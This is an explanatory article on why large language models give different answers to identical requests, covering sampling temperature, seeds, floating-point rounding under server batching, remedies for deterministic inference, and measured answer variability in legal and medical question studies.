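# Stability of AI answers over time, sampling runs and model versions

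## What counts as a stable answer, and how stability is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do not always give the same reply to the same request. The stability of a model's answers is the degree to which a question gets the same answer when someone asks it again, whether a minute later, a month later, or after the provider has replaced the model with a newer one. Engineers care about stability because software built on a model has to behave predictably, and researchers care because they want others to be able to repeat their experiments. It matters to ordinary users because they often ask questions they cannot answer themselves. They then have no way to check the answer against the truth, but they can ask again and compare the two answers.

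Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured stability systematically in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They took 500 disputes from US federal appeals cases in which the judges had split, condensed each to five paragraphs, and asked three 2024 models which side should win. Each model answered each identically worded question in 20 runs (a run is one complete answer to one request), with every available setting at its most predictable. One question concerned a Colorado law that closed certain criminal records to anyone who wanted them for direct-mail advertising. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme argued that the law violated their right to free speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured one side in 12 runs and the other in 8, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet split 11 to 9, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro split evenly. Someone who asked only once would have received a reasoned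 legal opinion with no sign that another run might favour the other side. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers from the study found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave to each argument.

Four things can lie behind a changed answer:

- The system may choose the model's words partly at random.
- The computers that run the model may arrive at slightly different numbers for the same request. Engineers at the company Thinking Machines Lab, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, trace this mainly to the varying load on the servers.
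- The provider may have changed something around the model, for instance a safety filter.
- The provider may have put a different model behind the same name.

In the Colorado case, the settings should have ruled out random choice, and the researchers had requested one specific version of each model. Numerical differences are therefore the most likely explanation, though Blair-Stanek and Van Durme caution that nobody outside the companies can be sure.

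### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text that range in English from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide gives the example "ChatGPT is great!", which breaks into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". At each step the model computes a score, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The system then picks one token, adds it to the text and starts over with the longer text as input. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, write the formula in this form:

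pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, yᵢ is its score, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the system picks each token.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so "yes" has a probability of 0.73 and "no" has 0.27. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4 and 2. The exponentials become 54.6 and 7.39, and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.88. With the same original scores, two independent runs would begin with the same token 61% of the time at temperature 1 and 79% of the time at temperature 0.5.

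As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scored token approaches 1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so systems skip the formula and always take the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Few people use a chatbot this way. Google Cloud lists 1.0 as the default temperature for its Gemini models, so a developer who changes nothing gets random sampling.

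Small differences at the start can grow, because once one run has written "yes" where another wrote "no", the model computes every later token from a different text. The legal questions included an instruction to think step by step, so each verdict came after a long analysis in which two runs could diverge at many points.

According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero, which in theory removes chance. Google describes responses at this setting as "mostly deterministic". When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny numerical difference on the server can reverse their order. Some newer models no longer accept a custom temperature. Anthropic returns an error when a customer sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't accept one either, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.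 GPT-6 Astra also doesn't provide logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, which would let a user see how close a decision was.

### What a random seed fixes

Some providers also let users set a seed, the number that starts a random number generator. Computers usually take their "random" numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Reusing a seed therefore repeats the draws, but the probabilities can still change. In the example above, at temperature 1, suppose the system writes "yes" if the number drawn is below 0.73 and "no" otherwise. A draw of 0.74 gives "no". With the same seed, the system draws 0.74 again tomorrow and, if the probabilities are unchanged, writes "no" again. If a numerical difference or an update has meanwhile raised the probability of "yes" to 0.75, the same draw gives "yes".

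OpenAI therefore promises only a "best effort" at repeatable answers. It also returns a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration of its servers and may change a few times a year. Even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, there is a small chance that the answer will differ. Microsoft, which documents the same feature, says some variability is "not uncommon". OpenAI may also be retiring the seed parameter. A user who asked on its developer forum *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* had found it marked as deprecated in one of the company's interfaces and missing from another.

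A fixed seed can even make an answer look more settled than it is. In the example, it would produce "no" every time, although the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.73. Greedy decoding has a similar drawback, since it returns the top-scored token however small its lead. Repeated answers under such settings show only that the procedure is repeatable. Seeing how the model's probabilities are spread over the possible answers requires sampling freely and counting the results.

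### Run to run, day to day, version to version

Studies of stability compare different things, and their figures are easy to confuse.

A run-to-run comparison sends the same request to the same model with the same settings within a short time. Ideally nothing has changed on the provider's side, so random sampling and numerical differences account for any variation. Lin (2026) points out in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that some research software caches a model's reply and returns the stored copy when the same request comes in again. The answers would then match perfectly, but the match would not show whether the model's answers are stable.

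A day-to-day comparison sends the same request to the same model name days or months apart. The name can be a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, is an identifier that is meant to refer to one fixed model and traditionally includes a date. An alias is a name that the provider may point at newer snapshots, as OpenAI did with chat-latest on October 7 and November 24, 2026.

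Even a model snapshot can change in behaviour. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* page states that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed for a given identifier, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it can change and occasionally alter its behaviour slightly. Such changes can also be improvements. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images, kept both names, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their tests.

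In a version-to-version comparison, researchers ask the same questions of two models that the provider distinguishes. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals was true or false, first in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5 and then in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini. They repeated every question ten times in each year, so the study includes a run-to-run comparison within each year and a version-to-version comparison between them.

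The repetitions are essential because any longer-term change has to be distinguished from run-to-run variation. With a 12 to 8 split, asking GPT-4o the Colorado question once in January and once in February would produce different answers about half the time, even if the provider had changed nothing. Comparing one answer from each month therefore gives only weak evidence about whether the model has changed.

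All these comparisons keep the wording of the question constant. Consistency across rephrased questions is a separate matter, which Lin discusses under the psychologists' term "parallel-forms reliability."

### Same wording or same answer

A measure of stability also has to define "the same". "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" are worded differently but give the same answer. Atil and colleagues measured whether both the text and the answer stayed the same when they asked five models each multiple-choice question ten times at temperature zero. On one task, in which the model had to pick out the humorous alteration of a film or band name, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but it did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any question.

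The right measure of stability depends on how the answer is used. Most people who ask a question care about the final answer and will hardly notice a difference in wording, but a program that searches the reply for a fixed phrase may fail if the wording changes.

Extracting that answer can introduce errors. Atil and colleagues admit that their extraction program relied on many hard-coded rules. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme instead sent the model a second request asking it to name the winning party, which in principle gives the model another chance to vary. Open-ended questions, such as requests for advice or a summary, have no option letter to extract, so someone has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. The measured stability will depend partly on how strictly they decide.

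### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate between two runs, which is the share of questions on which both give the same answer. With more than two runs, researchers can compute pairwise agreement, the share of all possible pairs of runs whose answers match. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme use the share of runs that return the most common answer, which cannot fall below 50% when there are two possible answers.

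Total agreement, a stricter measure, is the share of questions on which all N runs give the same answer, so one deviation in twenty runs counts as much as an even split. On the Colorado question, for example, GPT-4o gave one answer 12 times and another 8 times. The most common answer has a share of 60%, pairwise agreement is 49% (94 of 190 pairs), and the question fails on total agreement.

Total agreement also depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model gives its usual answer with 95% probability, five independent runs will all agree about 77% of the time, and twenty runs only about 36% of the time. Rates from studies with different numbers of runs therefore cannot be compared directly.

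Total agreement between runs is easily confused with accuracy. In the study by Cicek and colleagues, ChatGPT in 2025 was right in all ten runs on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong in all ten on 13.9%. Total agreement was therefore 86.8%, which the study reports as consistency. The 73% in *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press release about the study, counts only the hypotheses that ChatGPT judged correctly every time. It leaves out those ChatGPT got wrong every time, although those answers were just as stable.

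Raw agreement has a further weakness: some of it comes about by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers, give the formula as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side uses each answer. Take two runs over the same list of questions that each say "yes" 90% of the time and agree on 85% of the items. If the two had handed out their answers blindly in those proportions, both would say "yes" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both "no" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Had each run said "yes" only half the time, the same 85% would have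 given a kappa of 0.70.

Raw agreement of 85% is still correct when kappa is low, because the two measure different things. Raw agreement shows how likely a second run is to repeat the first. Kappa indicates whether the runs pick out the same items for a "yes" or a "no", which matters when a model sorts applications or grades essays. If a model answers "yes" to everything, raw agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because chance agreement is also 100%.

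A chance-corrected score depends on how chance is calculated. Cicek and colleagues also corrected ChatGPT's accuracy for guessing, which lowered the 2025 figure from 80% to about 60%. They set chance at 50%, but ChatGPT called nearly every hypothesis true and recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported ones. If chance is calculated from the actual proportions, as Cohen's formula requires, the study's figures allow a kappa of at most about 0.23.

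Two related measures appear in research on AI judgments. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, corrected for chance, and works with more than two runs and with ranked or numerical scores. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in numerical scores that comes from differences between items rather than between repeated scorings of the same item.

### Reliability and validity

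When they compare a model with itself, all of these measures concern reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. For models that act as judges, the usual term is test-retest reliability, or how closely a model's judgments match when it judges the same items again under the same conditions. Validity is whether a judgment measures what it is supposed to. Norman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical judge that compares two texts and always prefers whichever comes first. This judge would have perfect test-retest reliability, but its verdicts would carry no information about the texts.

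## Why identical requests can get different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, chance plays no part in the choice of tokens, so if two runs differ, the model must have computed different scores from the same text. The scores differ because computers round the result of every addition. The rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers, and on a shared server that order depends partly on how many other requests are running.

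### Rounding and the order of addition

A calculator that keeps only three digits can give two different answers for the sum of 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. It then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The calculator rounds correctly at every step in both cases. Mathematicians call this kind of addition non-associative because the result depends on how the terms are grouped.

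Open models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with about two and a half significant decimal digits. FP16, another 16-bit format, has a little over three. FP32 has about seven but takes twice the memory. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show that the order of addition can change a BF16 sum. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. If the two small numbers are added to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the sum stays 1. If they are added to each other first, they make 0.0043, which is just over half that gap, so adding 1 gives a sum that rounds up to 1.0078. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

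### From the server's load to the order of addition

Almost everything a language model computes involves long sums of this kind. The GPUs (graphics processors) that run the model split a long sum into portions, add up the portions in parallel and combine the partial results. The number of portions determines how the terms are grouped, and therefore how the sum is rounded.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains why the number of portions a sum is split into changes. Servers use dynamic batching, which means that they run many requests through the model together and let new ones join as others finish. This uses the hardware far more efficiently than answering requests one by one. The GPU routines, known as kernels, divide a sum in whichever way is fastest for the size of the batch. A nearly empty server might split a given sum four ways to keep the chip busy, while a full server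 might not split it at all. The number of other people's requests therefore changes how the sum is grouped, although their content never enters it.

The routines lack batch invariance, the property that a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests the server processes with it. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab described the problem in these terms in 2025. The common older explanation, that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, is incomplete according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), because the usual routines give identical results each time they receive an input of the same shape. The shape changes from run to run. Fixing the random seed or telling the software to use only deterministic routines therefore doesn't help, because a routine can be repeatable for each batch size and still give different results for different batch sizes.

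Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested the effect of batching on a small model. They ran each text alone, ran it alone again as a control, and then ran it in a batch. Batching changed some token choices, while the control run changed none. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the server switches between a few fixed ways of adding numbers rather than producing ever-changing noise. The effect also depended on the length of the text. With texts of 256 tokens, batching shifted the gap between the two leading scores at more than half of all steps, but with texts of 512 tokens it never did, so a developer who tested only the longer texts would miss the problem.

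Caching can also cause variation. Servers often keep the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this caching with requests sent one at a time, which rules out batching as a cause. Reuse still alters the arithmetic because the model processes fewer tokens in one pass. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared scores computed with and without the cache in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. With the default settings, the scores for Llama 3.1 8B matched exactly in only 3 of 14 comparisons. Asking the same question twice in quick succession may therefore change the result, because the first request fills the cache for the second.

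Identical requests can also get different answers on different hardware. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, point out that successive generations of Nvidia GPUs add numbers differently inside their matrix units, in ways that Nvidia does not document. They also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic: the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so requests that looked identical differed if they ran on different dates. Up to 37.6% of prompts then got different answers on different GPUs, where none would have otherwise.

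### Where two tokens are nearly tied

Most shifts in the scores have no visible effect, because the leading token keeps its lead. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, write down the exact condition for a change. Let z₁ be the score of the leading token and z₂ that of the runner-up, and suppose that different arithmetic shifts them by δ₁ and δ₂. The runner-up overtakes the leader when

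δ₂ − δ₁ > z₁ − z₂

In words, the errors must raise the runner-up's score relative to the leader's by more than the lead. The condition depends on how the errors compare with the lead, not on their total size.

Yuan and colleagues report an example from two BF16 runs of the same question under greedy decoding. The runs produced the same text up to a point where the next word could be "know" or "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the model wrote "know". In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". The first run's probabilities correspond to a difference of 0.125 between the two words' scores, which is exactly the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores lay in that range, the two runs differed by the smallest possible step in one score.

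The coarse number format also produces exact ties. When Du and colleagues ran a small model, TinyLlama, on 100 school-level maths problems in two number formats, the outputs diverged on 59. The two leading scores were exactly equal at the point of divergence in 30 of those 59 cases, so the median lead was zero, compared with more than 2.5 on the problems where the outputs agreed. The rounding errors inside the model were just as large in both groups, so whether the outputs diverged depended on the size of the lead.

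How close a near-tie has to be for batching to change the top token depends on the model and the number format. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's main test, with a small model in FP16, batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at all 62 the lead was below 0.05. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of token choices in five larger open models in BF16, and a few of these changes overturned leads of more than 2. In four of the models, the replacement was always among the three top-scored tokens. In the fifth, a reasoning model (a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers), it was among the top eight only 88% of the time.

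### After the first different token

Changes at fewer than 1% of steps can still affect much of an answer, because an answer can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens and the model computes each one from all the text before it. Chu and colleagues measured a rate of 0.48% for Llama 3.1 8B on one maths benchmark. If the risk were the same at every step, the first change would come after about 200 tokens on average.

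Gond and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 350 requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations, one at a time, with the length fixed at 512 tokens. They then sent the same requests to a server with dynamic batching at a rate of six per second. Typically the first few hundred tokens of the two answers were identical, and some answers matched to the end. The researchers also counted how many tokens matched between the first divergence and the second. For most requests that number was close to zero, meaning the answers differed again almost immediately after they first diverged.

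Yuan and colleagues describe small errors accumulating as the model writes, but measurements by Chu and colleagues point to a more abrupt process. Chu and colleagues tracked the intermediate results that the model stores for each token. The difference between a batched and an unbatched run stayed flat while the two texts were the same, then jumped at the first changed token, by a factor of about 41 for Llama 3.1 8B. Long answers are thus more fragile mainly because they contain more points where two tokens can be nearly tied. Reasoning models are affected most. Du and colleagues found that these models' outputs in two number formats were identical 10 to 15 percentage points less often than those of ordinary chat models of the same size.

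### Effects on text, answers and accuracy

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these factors affect test results. They ran four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated each set-up in the three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for two mathematics benchmarks.

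| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 in the first row is the figure given as "up to 9% variation" in the study's abstract. It is a standard deviation, so the best and worst of the 12 set-ups must have been at least 17 points apart. However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 points. The spread was far smaller on MATH500, which has more problems. Answer length varied even more than the scores. On AIME'24, the standard deviation of answer length for the same problem averaged about 9,200 tokens for the first model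 in the table and 119 for the last. In FP32, this standard deviation was zero for all four models.

Researchers who want a reliable score can also sample at random and average over many runs. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 runs per problem on AIME'24, the spread between set-ups fell below one point for every model in every format.

These 12 set-ups differ in hardware as well as in batch size. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, varied only the load. They gave two larger models the 1,319 school-level maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark at temperature zero, first eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems (60%) and the final answer on 33 (2.5%). With Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points for both models, at around 94%. The overall score alone would not have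 revealed these changes, while a word-for-word comparison would have made the models seem very unstable even though few final answers changed.

A provider can also run the same model weights in different number formats, such as BF16 on one server and FP16 on another, depending on default settings. Du and colleagues compared these two formats on identical hardware. Repeated runs in the same format matched exactly, but 49% to 100% of outputs differed between formats, depending on the model and the task. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs for a standard set of coding tasks, the programs from the two formats were identical only 26% of the time, but they passed or failed the same tests 98% of the time.

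On 100 maths problems, the same model got 27 right in BF16 and 28 in FP16. But nine problems came out right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the number format decided whether 19 of the 100 answers were correct. With Llama 3.2 3B, which solved 66% of the problems, only 2% changed in this way. Du and colleagues acknowledge that two models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Remedies and their costs

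Since batching causes much of the variation, a server could reduce it by processing one request at a time. That would waste most of the hardware's capacity, so engineers have looked for other solutions.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant GPU routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. SGLang, an open-source serving program, adopted them within weeks. LMSYS's launch post, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), describes a test in which 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in the new mode. The new mode took 34% longer on average, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab had reported for its own first version.

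The slowdown comes from giving up optimisations that depend on the batch. Gond and colleagues measured 527 trillion operations per second for a standard matrix multiplication on their GPU and at most 194 trillion for the batch-invariant one. The slowdown affects every request on the server. In one of their tests, a server was handling 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower routines and the rate fell to 415.

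The slowdown can be much greater on larger models spread over four GPUs. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its normal mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast routines but fixes in advance the settings that the server would otherwise choose according to the batch. It took only about 1.1 times as long as normal operation. However, the fixed settings have to suit the traffic. On long documents, settings tuned for short chats took up to four times as long as settings tuned for those documents. *CoRun* (2026) describes a related approach that pads every batch to a standard shape so that ordinary routines always add numbers in the same order.

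**Computing in FP32.** FP32 rounds more finely, so the shifts in token scores rarely change which token ranks first. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32 over the same 32,640 steps. But FP32 roughly doubles memory use and computing time. Yuan and colleagues therefore developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and in their test fewer than 3.4% of problems still produced diverging answers.

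LayerCast makes differences rare but doesn't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that three types of GPU still computed slightly different numbers when using it. Their alternative, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition. Its multiplications gave identical results on all three types of GPU, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast.

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, lets the server generate text with its fast routines and checks the result afterwards. After every few dozen tokens, the model processes that text again in a block of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. If the check yields the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. If not, it keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check and continues from there. In both cases it replaces the stored intermediate results with those from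 the check, because small differences in them could change a later token.

Checking is fast because the model can process a block of existing tokens in parallel, whereas it has to write new ones one after another. More than half of the requests in the researchers' tests needed no correction. Only requests that require a repeatable answer add this overhead. In the test with 11 requests, the server processed 911 tokens per second, almost as many as without the check. If every request requires a repeatable answer, the advantage disappears. In a comparison by Xin and colleagues with a smaller model, requests then took four to five times as long as with Detent.

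Chu and colleagues' MarginGate runs the same kind of check only on near-ties, where the top token's lead falls below a threshold. They compared three of the methods on one GPU with a batch of eight. The figures show the extra time each method took relative to ordinary BF16.

| Model | LayerCast | LLM-42 | MarginGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 133.4% | 69.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 354.3% | 64.6% | 29.0% |
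| Qwen2.5-7B | 346.9% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 373.6% | 47.5% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 345.1% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

Fewer than 1.3% of tokens ever change, but a single missed change can alter the rest of an answer. The threshold therefore has to be high, which limits the savings. For Llama 3.1 8B, Chu and colleagues had to set it at 4, which meant checking every step where the top token was up to about 55 times as probable as the runner-up, or 19% of all steps. For the reasoning model in the last row, the method checked half of all steps, and checking every step would have been faster.

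Du and colleagues tested a lighter fix for differences between number formats. When the two highest scores are almost equal, their method recomputes only the final step, which produces the scores, in FP32. This added less than 4% to the running time and raised the share of identical outputs from 41% to 63% for TinyLlama on the maths problems. Recomputing that step for every token was slower and reached only 60%, because it changed choices that had been stable. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight and above, so the method is unsuitable for a busy server.

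**Training for wider margins.** Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the model instead of the server. During additional training, they penalised the model whenever its top token led the runner-up by less than a set margin:

penalty = max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

They set the margin m at twice the shift that batching stayed below in 99.9% of cases, because the leading token's score may fall by that shift while the runner-up's rises by the same amount. The training reduced changed tokens by 35% and the share of diverging outputs from 53.8% to 38.1%. Running the model takes no extra computation, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and the researchers could train only models of about half a billion parameters or fewer. The penalty strengthens the model's preference for the leading token whether or not that token is right.

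### Which services offer a deterministic mode

vLLM and SGLang both offer a deterministic mode to anyone who runs a model on their own hardware, but it is off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still described the feature as beta in late 2026 and listed the models on which the developers had tested it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page explains that the mode also covers random sampling, so the same seed produces the same answer at temperatures above zero. But Xin and colleagues found that the seeded answers changed in all 20 of their tests when one other request in the batch used a different sampling method.

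Whether deterministic modes give exactly repeatable results depends on the model. Qin and colleagues varied the batch size, how the server splits up a prompt, the use of the cache, and whether the model reads a text in one go or writes it token by token. They checked whether the scores matched to the last bit, which is a stricter test than comparing the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison, while one SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading a text in one go and writing it token by token. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations showed mismatches in every category. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, Vosti, around a mathematical proof that such variations cannot change the scores. It passed all 5,488 comparisons and generated tokens faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's.

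AI developers also want this for training their models. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another recomputes the probability of each token to adjust the model. Xin and colleagues found that, with standard settings, the two programs agreed exactly on between 1% and 48% of tokens, and such mismatches can make training collapse. According to Qin and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek has built batch-invariant routines into the software it uses to train its V4 model.

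The large commercial services offer no comparable assurance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make hedged statements about repeatability, but these do not commit them to returning the same result for a request regardless of what else their servers are processing. The slowdown is an obvious reason for caution, and LMSYS itself recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. A customer who needs exact repeatability can run an open model in a deterministic mode, but cannot control how a commercial provider batches requests.

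## How much answers vary from run to run

In 2024, Atil and colleagues tested whether models were repeatable at temperature zero, as many developers assumed. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3, and Mixtral 8x7B ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with a fixed seed. Four tasks were puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, and four were exam subjects from the benchmark MMLU. On some tasks, a model's best run scored 5 to 15 percentage points above its worst.

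Agreement between runs depended heavily on the task. On questions about whether a set of directions led back to the starting point, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions and identical text for 46%. In college mathematics, it gave the same answer in all ten runs for only 50% of the questions, and its text was never identical across all ten. Llama 3 70B gave the same answer every time for 25% of the mathematics questions, and Mixtral did so for 7%.

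The study's abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. Atil and colleagues calculated the best possible score by counting a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst by counting it only if all ten did, so the gap is not a difference between two runs. GPT-4o's best and worst possible scores in college mathematics were 88% and 44%, which means it got 44 of the 100 questions right in some runs and wrong in others.

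### Repeated questions in medicine and law

Answers from newer models still vary, and many recent measurements come from medicine. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) used chatbots the way patients do. In July 2026, they typed 150 questions about coughs, asthma, breathlessness and similar complaints into the public websites of ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, then entered them all again. Physicians counted two answers as consistent if they would lead the patient to do the same thing, even if the wording differed.

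ChatGPT was consistent on 94.0% of the questions, Gemini on 89.3% and Grok on 84.7%. On the remaining 9, 16 and 23 questions, the second answer differed in a way that mattered, such as how urgently the patient should see a doctor. The two rounds were about ten days apart, and the researchers could not tell whether the providers had changed anything in between, so the figures may include day-to-day change as well as run-to-run variation.

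Exam questions give cleaner comparisons because nobody has to interpret the answer. *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5 ...* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 300 multiple-choice questions about eye disease, asking each question three times with each of two prompts. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which can compare more than two runs and corrects for agreement by chance. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.966, DeepSeek-R1 0.904, Gemini 3 Flash 0.860 and GPT-4 0.842. GPT-5, which was newer than o3, scored only 0.668.

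Such figures depend on the questions as much as on the model. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking in the medical laboratory professional title examination* reports kappa over three rounds on each of the four papers of a Chinese laboratory exam. DeepSeek-R1's kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, well below its score on the eye questions, and ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking's ranged from 0.75 to 0.81.

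The question format also affects how often models repeat their answers. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* compares ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2 across separate sessions. On questions with a single correct option, all four repeated their answers 93% to 95% of the time. On questions where several options could be correct, they did so 72% to 84% of the time, presumably because changing one choice changes the whole answer.

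Variation also tends to cluster in a few questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 answered eight questions about each of two cancer research papers 30 times. Its overall stability was 92.3%. Eleven of the 16 items got the same response in all 30 runs, and all 37 deviating responses came from the other five.

Answers seem to vary more when the task is reading images. *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones* reports a test in which ChatGPT and Gemini checked the same dental X-rays several times for pulp stones, small calcified lumps inside teeth. ChatGPT gave the same verdict every time on 62.5% of the images and Gemini on 37.5%. When Gemini had to name the affected tooth, its answers varied on every image.

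The largest set of repeated runs on legal questions is still Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's, with 20 runs on each of 500 disputes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its verdict at least once on 10.6% of the disputes, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. These disputes had split the judges, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models change their answers to routine legal questions.

The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and the correlations between their stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18. So if one model's answer to a question is unstable, a lawyer can't infer that another model's answer will be too.

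### Stable totals and unstable items

A model's total score can stay almost constant while its individual answers change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 took a 335-question exam five times and scored between 60% and 62% every time, but it answered between 21% and 33% of the questions differently from one attempt to the next.

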